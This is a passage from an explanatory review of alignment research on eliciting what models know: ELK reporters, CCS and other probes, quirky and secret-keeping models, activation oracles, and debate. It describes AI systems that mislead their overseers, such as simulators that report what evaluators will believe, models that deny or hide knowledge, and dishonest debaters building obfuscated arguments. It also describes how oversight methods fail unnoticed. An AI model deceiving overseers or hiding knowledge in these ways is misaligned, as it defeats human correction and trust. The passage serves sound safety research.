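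To say whether an object is in a certain place, the honest reporter needs the object's exact pattern of cells and has to look for it in the predictor's grid. The simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave and what they look like from a distance. For an object that fills 1,000 by 1,000 cells, the pattern could take up to a million bits to store and a million comparisons to check, while the people's rule for it might still be as short as "moves one step diagonally". With large enough objects, the simulator can be both shorter and faster than the honest reporter.

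The example proves only that this is possible. A large pattern made of repeated parts could have a short description, and we can't infer from the Game of Life how the two reporters would compare in a real neural network. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a preference for simple rules will favour honesty.

This computational worry differs from the one raised by the cryptographic results, where the data determine a rule that no efficient learner can find. Here, the length of the honest reporter matters because it and the simulator fit the labels equally well. If the labels correctly covered enough cases of undetectable tampering, the simulator would fit them worse, however short it was, but training would still have to find the honest reporter.

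### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and, for each one, try to construct a case in which it fails. They count a remedy as defeated if it fails in any plausible case, even an unlikely one. A counterexample therefore shows that a remedy is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

Some of the remedies involve labeling cases that would fool an ordinary observer. For instance, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive other people watching the footage, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that copied this observer would get the answer wrong, but one that simulated a more careful observer, who checks all 100 weaknesses, would get it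 right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

AI assistants could help people understand such attacks, which is part of the purpose of debate and related methods. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. Even so, gradient descent may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that produces explanations people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. When computation is limited, the predictor could still use tricks that the assisted humans do not know.

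A more speculative method, imitative generalization, searches directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the improved model to label the hard cases. That model could match the predictor's knowledge, but it might not contain anything recognizable as a diamond. People could then use it to predict the footage without knowing how to use it to answer their question about the diamond.

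Each remedy rules out one simulator but leaves a better-informed one that imitates the best evaluator available to the developers. Similarly, in Theorem 5.2, adding conditions to the training set rules out some wrong agents, but the tie remains as long as the evaluator would still be wrong under some condition outside that set.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Developers could also break the tie by adding a penalty to the training loss for some feature that simulators are likely to have. These are the main proposals:

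| What training penalizes | Why this might favour the honest reporter | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than modelling a person | Translation may be more complex if the predictor is very large |
| Computation time | The honest reporter can reuse inferences the predictor has already made | Human-style inference may be quick on the training questions |
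| Using late stages of the prediction | The predictor may work out where the diamond is before it works out the final footage | It may work out what people will believe even earlier |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation depends on one predictor's details, while a simulator needs only the footage | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
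| Inconsistency across situations | A simulator's answers may show strange patterns when people compare many of them | A simulator can adjust its answers to remove those patterns |

The penalty for using late stages fails when a skilled robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Right after the tampering, the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it has already computed that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could learn to stop there and output "safe".

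Comparing answers across many situations can expose a simulator even when people don't understand how the tampering works. Suppose a plan repeatedly reads one location in the camera's memory. The predictor assigns such plans a 49% chance of successful tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, while people think both chances are 1%. People see reassuring footage in about half of these cases, and they attribute it to tampering and to a successful defence equally often.

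A reporter that simulates them therefore gives each explanation a probability of about 25%. But it almost never reports both, because either is enough to explain the footage. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 6% of cases. An honest reporter treats the explanations as independent, so people could penalize the negative correlation without knowing why the memory access matters.

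A simulator could learn to look for such correlations and adjust its answers to hide them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, and that with a very large predictor it might take less computation than honest translation. They are much less sure of this than of their earlier counterexamples, and they think some consistency check might make honest translation take much less computation than cheating.

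Christiano and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center were fairly optimistic overall about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some solution works even in the worst case. The center evaluated 30 proposals in the first round of a public contest and awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

### Whether training is really indifferent

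The 2026 theorem depends mostly on the premise that the training strategy is "indifferent" between two agents. Friedl and colleagues use this term to mean that, for all the developers know, the strategy may produce either one, so indifference is partly a matter of what the developers know. Given this premise, the conclusion follows almost immediately once both agents fit the training data. The theorem is therefore most useful for identifying what a solution must provide, which is some reason to expect the honest agent.

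The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. But gradient descent may systematically favour one of two solutions with the same loss, even if its only feedback concerns behaviour. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the rank of a LoRA update strongly affected whether students acquired their teacher's preference from number lists. The theorem doesn't rule out such a bias towards honesty.

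Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels can avoid some of its mistakes. They suggest that, for a model with a good prior understanding of a task, the intended rule may be simpler than a rule that reproduces the errors. But they expect models to still learn systematic errors that follow a simple pattern, such as rewards for agreeing with the user.

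A bias towards honesty could also weaken the effect of Theorem 5.1, which assumes that the agent is exactly optimal. Suppose training chooses the reporter with the shortest total description of itself and the labels, and the simulator takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the honest reporter. If the simulator gives each mistaken label a probability of 99% and the honest reporter gives it 1%, the simulator saves about 6.6 bits per mistake. Training would then choose the simulator only if there were more than about 150 mistakes, or 0.015% of a million labels. With fewer mistakes, it would choose the honest reporter even though that reporter earned slightly less reward. The honest reporter has no such margin if the simulator takes fewer bits to describe.

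Harris and colleagues tried to influence the choice by telling the model how reliable its evaluator was. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying "incorrect" and a reward of s, the evaluator's suggestibility, for agreeing with the user. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt described its level. The researchers then tested the model with a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all.

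The model wrongly approved answers at an average rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. However, three of the nine training runs did not overcome the model's original tendency to agree. The test was also easier than the vault problem because the right answer earned a higher reward than agreement whenever s was below 1. Training had therefore already rewarded the model for correcting users when the description was strict enough.

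Another experiment used no examples of the desired behaviour. Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. It gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. Before this training, the figure was 82.0%, so the labels probably helped preserve an ability that the slanted articles would otherwise have weakened further.

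When tampering is undetectable, describing a perfect evaluator to the model might not be enough to get honest answers. The description could refer to an evaluator who knows where the diamond is or to one who reasons perfectly from the footage. Training with weaker evaluators would not necessarily distinguish between the two.

### Access to internals and the meaning of certainty

Friedl and colleagues define an agent purely as a rule that assigns a policy to each set of conditions, so two networks that always behave alike count as the same agent, even if they reach their answers differently. In practice, developers can also inspect a model's activations, and if they could reliably read its beliefs there, they could reward answers that matched those beliefs. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, and researchers have tried probes and consistency tests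 for related purposes.

Access to a model's internals doesn't automatically solve the problem. If one neuron clearly tracked the diamond, researchers could easily check it, but Christiano and colleagues are concerned about models in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the internal computation. Researchers would then have to choose between many possible interpretations, and with a flexible one they might see the structure they were looking for even if it wasn't there. They would therefore need some of the same checks and penalties as developers who train a reporter.

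The theorem also rules out only a strategy that is certain to produce an honest agent. It allows one that does so 999 times in 1,000. Evidence for such a figure is hard to get, because both kinds of agent pass every test that the evaluator can mark correctly. Researchers can estimate how often training produces each kind in artificial settings where they know the truth and withhold it from the evaluator, but the results might not carry over to a more capable model.

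For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data and penalties, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. If each of ten reporters had an independent 30% chance of being honest, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one was honest. Reporters built from the same predictor probably share many biases, so the real figure could be much lower. The method would also fail if training rewarded some reporters simply for raising alarms.

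### Questions about concepts the model does not use

Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. These assumptions set aside what Christiano and colleagues call ontology mismatch, in which the predictor's concepts differ from ours. Christiano's group regards this mismatch as a central difficulty, and it is why a translation might be so complicated.

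In some cases, the right translation is unclear even to someone who knows all the facts. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes influenza, and ask a model that knows about viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would want the model to answer "yes" if the guests had infected one another, because something real produces the pattern that people call miasma, but "no" if someone had poisoned them. They don't require a solution to handle such borderline questions. Whether a thief has taken a diamond is a much clearer question, even if the predictor represents only atoms.

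Friedl and colleagues list the shared variables as a limitation. They also list the restriction to questions about the values of variables, which excludes questions about what causes what. They assume that the evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption they call overly optimistic. Some of their results, including Theorem 5.1, apply only where the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. The vault's owner may act on the answer, so those results don't directly cover a reporter whose answers help decide which plan the system carries out.

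## Experiments in finding what a model takes to be true

The impossibility theorems leave open whether researchers can read a model's beliefs from its activations. Several groups have tried, usually on questions whose answers they knew but withheld from the method.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for truth without labels by using the logical rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

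Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns every yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The language model processes both, and the researchers record its activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two groups of activations comes from the final word. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

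A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. Call these probabilities p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for two of 0.5, and 1.45 for two of 0.9.

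Swapping every true and false answer a probe gives can leave its loss unchanged, so the method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't show which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, though they also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets. The averages leave out one model that had already been trained on most of the datasets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for a bias towards one answer. A probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. Another test put a series of wrong answers at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same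 model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

### Other features with the same loss

The argument for CCS assumes that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of the questions has this consistency. Let h be any rule that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, for example according to whether it has an even number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules.

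The theorem does not predict which rule training will find, and a linear probe may not be able to express every such rule. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with the language model Chinchilla. They gave it film reviews and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Unsupervised probes distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well without these words, but accuracy fell to chance (50%) when they were added. Two simpler methods had learned to detect the added word, and so had CCS in many of its runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights.

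Random nouns rarely appear at the end of real reviews, so another experiment used a more natural addition. Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a subtler version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies, while the simpler methods mostly gave the right one.

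A plot of the activations showed that the review's sentiment was still present, though less prominent than Alice's stated opinion. The training objective did not identify the sentiment.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model has few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them and pick out its own beliefs. They argue that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Stricter consistency rules might not help either, since a well-simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. In that case the probe would have the same problem as a reporter that simulates its evaluator.

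### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

A probe is most useful when it reports the truth while the model's output is wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes can do this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), fine-tuning eight open models on each of twelve datasets. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, an addition problem with Bob in the prompt was labeled "true" only when the first digit of the stated sum was one too high.

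The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe could fit the training data by tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model will give, because the two differ only for Bob.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On hard questions, a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts had an AUROC of 0.87, and one trained with Bob's labels in Bob's contexts had 0.53. The share of this gap that another probe recovers is

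(AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53).

The best method, logistic regression on pairs of "true" and "false" texts, reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap. When it did not have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually gave the correct answer in Bob's contexts, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's answer, presumably because those layers prepare the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over chance was at least 95% of the best at any layer. They could identify this layer from Alice's questions alone, so preferring early layers helped them choose between two rules that fit the labels equally well.

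CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This is a poor result for a method whose main attraction is that it can use questions nobody can label. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. For one model, Mistral 7B, mixing several prompt styles reduced the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe went from 87% to 83%.

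These models are probably easier to read than a model that had learned to mislead people over long training. Bob's mistakes are simple, and the researchers added them with LoRA, which changes a model only slightly. When they adjusted all the weights instead, the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with LoRA.

### Weak labels and a model's own labels

Another approach changes the model's answers instead of reading its activations. In 2023, Collin Burns and other colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on imperfect labels from a weaker one. They hoped the labels would point to a concept the strong model already had, so that it would do better than the weaker model.

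Later results are mixed. Mallen and colleagues found two datasets on which models had trouble learning the mistakes at all, which supports the idea. But when Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on a weaker model's demonstrations, the models often remained far below their hidden ability.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports another case where weak labels were inadequate. The task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. People labelled the training examples with 53.8% accuracy, and prompting a model with these labels did not bring out its full ability. With correct labels, a model reached about 80% accuracy.

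Wen and colleagues proposed discarding the human labels and letting the model label the data itself. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − contradictions.

The first part is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from all the others. The second counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two.

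One example has two pairs of opposing claims. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. A consistent labelling marks exactly one claim in each pair as true, so there are four possible labellings. The one in which honesty and correct code are more harmless scores best because it fits what a pretrained model has already learned about the word "harmless". CCS does not use the meaning of the question in this way.

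Finding the best labelling of thousands of examples is infeasible, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It fixes contradictions along the way and occasionally accepts a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Trained on the dataset's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
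| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | not tested | 79.7 | 80.5 |

The labels in the third row came from single human annotators, and those in the other rows were correct. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average it scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels, but it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

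They then designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. In each pair of poems, one mentioned the sun, and the researchers declared that one better. ICM did no better than guessing. The unlabelled poems contained all the information needed to apply this rule, but didn't indicate that the researchers had chosen it.

ICM's good results therefore depend on the wanted concept being prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues present the mutual-prediction score as an answer to the objection from Farquhar's group, but it is only a partial answer, because if every prompt included Alice's opinion, labels that matched it would also be easy to predict from one another.

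### Secrets and activation oracles

Some researchers train a model to withhold a specific piece of information so that they know what a method should find. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever writing it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by using tools that inspect its activations.

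Their larger study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of model. One acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it, and the other follows an encoded instruction it won't reveal. A smaller model served as the auditor and tried to guess each secret.

The most effective technique was to write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. With this technique, or a similar one in which the model writes the user's next message, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the gender and the instruction. It worked poorly for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but worked better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

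Tools that read activations also helped, though less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is often missing from the activations at that moment. An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for these tools on the secret word. Training on little besides the secret had biased the activations towards it, and the advantage shrank when the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

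Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, replaced specialised tools with a language model that answers questions about activations. The oracle is a copy of the target model with LoRA fine-tuning. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the target to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling it to the same length:

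h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The oracle trained on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a secret. Some were questions about the target's instructions or the content of a text, and in others the task was to give the words just before or after the activations. The oracle still named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads activations. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

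Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the models' activations on a text containing only a name. The oracle answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly, so asking them directly would have revealed far more. They did much worse on yes-or-no versions of the questions, which suggests that they may not have represented the facts firmly.

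Activation oracles often guess. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and other details, but they describe the capability gains as marginal and report that false answers are still frequent. They also discuss "text inversion", where an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that, as any reader of the text could. When this happens, a correct answer is little evidence of what the target model itself believes.

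Repeating the question makes an oracle more reliable. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the 19.4% of cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement among twenty answers was the best measure of confidence for free-text replies. They needed five known secret words to tune this measure.

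An oracle's failure to report a concept is weaker evidence than an answer it gives. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that were not built for such experiments. Chinese developers train models such as Qwen3 to censor subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models often give false answers on those subjects but occasionally give true ones, so they contain at least some of the facts. The researchers asked 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts, which they collected from an uncensored model and checked with another.

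The three techniques that worked best were showing the model truthful answers on other topics, fine-tuning it on unrelated examples of honesty, and removing the usual chat format so that it continued a document instead. One such document contrasted a censored Chinese AI with an "Unbiased AI". No technique removed all the false answers. But when asked to judge its own replies, a censored model detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored one.

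The document works by getting the model to play a different character. Casademunt and colleagues could tell that this character was more truthful because they knew the facts. An auditor who didn't know them would have two sets of answers and no obvious reason to prefer the second. Concealment may also become harder to detect, since *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger models are better at hiding knowledge.

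### The 2026 stress test

Most tests of unsupervised methods use tidy data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with three problems that are likely to arise in real use. They assumed developers have a pretrained model, hard questions without labels, and much easier questions with labels. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each claim without written reasoning.

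They compared CCS with several alternatives. One simpler unsupervised probe, based on principal component analysis (PCA), uses the direction in which the paired activations differ most. An easy-to-hard probe trains on labelled statements about which number is larger, in the hope that it will also work on harder questions. Bootstrapped prompting prompts the model with examples it labelled itself, then repeats the process. This method is similar to ICM but takes less compute, and it was about as accurate in earlier work.

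**Salient features other than truth.** The first dataset contained school maths problems from GSM8K, each with one right and one wrong solution. The researchers then made one solution to each problem, chosen at random, stand out. When the prompt said that a professor agreed with that solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of these features to the model.

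Naturally occurring features caused similar trouble. For LIAR, a collection of political statements, the model was prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. For a set of online comments, the model was prompted to judge whether each was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

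**Imbalanced training sets.** Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and trained on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use these training sets. That probe reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when trained on balanced data.

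The subtraction step in CCS shows why the balance of correct and incorrect claims might matter. Suppose true texts lie at +1 along some direction and false texts at −1. In a balanced set, the "Yes" texts average 0 and so do the "No" texts, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. If every claim in the set is correct, all the "Yes" texts lie at +1 and all the "No" texts at −1. Subtracting the averages then moves every point to 0 and erases the difference between true and false texts. With 99% correct claims, the variance along this direction is about 4% of its value in a balanced set, and many other features could become more prominent as a result.

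On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got much worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as with balanced data, or better, which the same reasoning does not explain. For the command data, the team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), reports that unsupervised methods already did poorly on the balanced set because of prominent features such as length. Those low scores therefore don't measure the effect of imbalance alone.

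**Questions with no factual answer.** The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the politics. If G is the set of maths scores and X an equal mixture of maths and political scores, the measure of success is

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X).

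It approaches 1 when the political scores all lie near the average maths score, and equals ½ when the two sets look the same. Some methods did well on the maths, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If both sets have the same average, 60% means the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores.

The methods failed in different ways. Some learned to separate maths from politics, a consistent distinction that has nothing to do with truth. Bootstrapped prompting labelled politically liberal answers as correct.

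The team tried two remedies. One combined the CCS loss with training on the labelled easy questions, so that the unlabelled data would supply candidate concepts and the easy labels would exclude irrelevant ones. The other combined 128 or 256 probes, weighted by their agreement with one another or their accuracy on the easy questions, in the hope that at least some had learned the right concept. Both sometimes helped. For example, ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature in LIAR, but no ensembles avoided toxicity in the online comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had earlier proposed a fix for CCS, but it made no appreciable difference to the problem with the professor.

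No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges. This is strong evidence that good results on standard benchmarks are not enough reason to trust these methods. It is weaker evidence about unsupervised elicitation in general, because the study tested no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods and used models well behind those of late 2026. The study also did not consider models that deliberately interfere with the test, which could make the problem harder.

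### Which condition failed

The four conditions separate results that would otherwise all look like low accuracy:

| Condition | Failures in these experiments |
|---|---|
| Present | No fact settles a value judgement. A secret-keeper that refuses at once may have no trace of the secret in its activations |
| Identifiable | Truth and Alice's opinion satisfy the same loss. Unlabelled poems fit any taste in poetry |
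| Efficiently learnable | No clear case |
| Elicitable | Models trained on Bob's mistakes or to keep a secret answer wrongly, though a probe or another prompt can recover the right answer |

The most common failures are failures of identifiability, which more computation would not fix. Even a perfect search for the lowest CCS loss could find the professor's opinion instead of the truth, because the loss does not favor the truth.

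The training set with only safe commands fits between two rows. It had no malicious examples, so the data lacked the contrast between safe and malicious commands. The larger model could still represent that difference, as the easy-to-hard probe showed.

The third row is empty partly because of the choice of experiments. Linear probes are easy to train, and ICM's approximate search came close to the results obtained with correct labels, even though an exact search was infeasible. Nobody in these studies hid the truth in a parity-like combination of activations, where a linear probe would find nothing and training a more flexible probe might be infeasible.

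### Failing unnoticed

Developers find an ordinary classifier's mistakes by comparing its answers with correct labels. An unsupervised method is most valuable where those labels don't exist, but its own measures of success can look just as good when it fails. A probe that finds the professor's opinion instead of what the model takes to be true can still have a low loss, give confident answers and never contradict itself.

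Testing a probe on easier questions can reveal that it has learned the wrong feature only if that feature gives wrong answers to some of those questions. Suppose a probe has learned to predict a professor's answers instead of the truth. If the professor is right about 95% of the questions people can check, the probe will make about five mistakes in a test of 100, and a developer may attribute them to noise. If the professor is right about all of them, even a very long test will not reveal the problem.

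Agreement between methods can also be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA made similar predictions more often than their accuracies would explain, even though PCA does not use the consistency rule. Two methods that both find the most prominent feature will agree whether or not that feature is truth.

Published accuracies may also depend on labels that would be missing in real use. Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true", and chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. Without such labels, a developer could choose the wrong layer or reverse every answer without any warning.

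Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a distraction, such as a character's opinion, and checking whether the probe follows it. This can expose a bad method without any labels for the original question, because the researchers know which opinion they inserted. But it only tests for distractions someone has thought of. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method could pass every planned check and still miss those violations, and the developer might learn of the failure only after they had caused harm.

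## What an overseer with less computing power can check

An unsupervised probe can fail without anyone noticing because there are no labels to check it against. An overseer can also make mistakes when it has all the evidence, because its computing power is limited. A judge may have a complete argument but miss the one false step, or a developer may have every weight of a model but not find the one input on which it misbehaves. With unlimited computation, the judge could find the step and the developer could find the input.

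### How debate saves work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. One system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by citing a library's documentation. The opponent replies that the installed version of the library behaves differently, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

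Debate saves the judge computation by following a single branch of the argument. If every claim rests on two subclaims and the debate goes down 20 levels, the full argument ends in about a million elementary steps, and the judge examines one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE this way. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation, so an honest debater always knows which branch of an opponent's false argument contains the flaw.

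### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems (*Debate update*, 2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

Factoring is a simple example. Suppose N is the product of two secret 500-digit primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime and offers two subclaims, that N has no factor from 2 up to some number X and that it has none from X up to the square root of N. The smaller prime lies in one of these ranges, so exactly one subclaim is false. If the dishonest debater chooses X so that both ranges seem equally likely to contain it, the honest debater can only guess which subclaim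 to attack. A debater that always knew which subclaim was false could find the prime by repeatedly halving the range, after about 1,660 answers.

Barnes and Christiano also give a method in formal logic that works for any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "A implies F". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is false, the first assertion is false, and if A is true, the second one is. Splitting each assertion again, with new statements B and C, gives four assertions, and still only one of them is false:

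| A | B | C | The false assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true | either | B implies A |
| false | false | either | (B implies A) implies A |
| true | either | true | C implies (A implies F) |
| true | either | false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions. If neither debater knows anything about the added statements, the most either can say about any one assertion is that it is 99.9% likely to be true.

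In one debate, an honest argument has 1,024 correct steps, but a dishonest opponent insists that one must be wrong. In another, a dishonest argument of the same length has one false step, which the honest opponent can't locate. In both debates, the judge hears one side vouch for every step and the other give each step a 0.1% chance of being false. A judge who checks 100 steps at random finds the flaw in the dishonest argument only about 10% of the time. Checking nearly all the steps would usually find it, but that takes about as much work as checking the argument without a debate.

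A judge might learn to distrust the factoring argument, because a mistake in the proof of a primality test should be much easier to find than a 500-digit factor. Barnes and Christiano accept this and don't expect that example to cause trouble. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no way to distinguish these from honest arguments. Honest arguments were also long, and many of their steps all had to be correct. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. This evidence is informal, since they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

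Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. These are roughly the claims for which one debater can write out a complete proof that the judge can check using coin tosses. This is a severe limit, because experts are often justifiably 90% sure of things for which they could never write such a proof in terms a layperson could follow.

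In doubly-efficient debate, a protocol from 2024, the debaters write out the whole argument, and the judge needs to examine only one step. The debaters' work still grows with the size of the full argument, which for many questions is far too large to write out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the short debates without requiring anyone to find the flaw. In their protocol, the first debater, the prover, makes the claims, and the second, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

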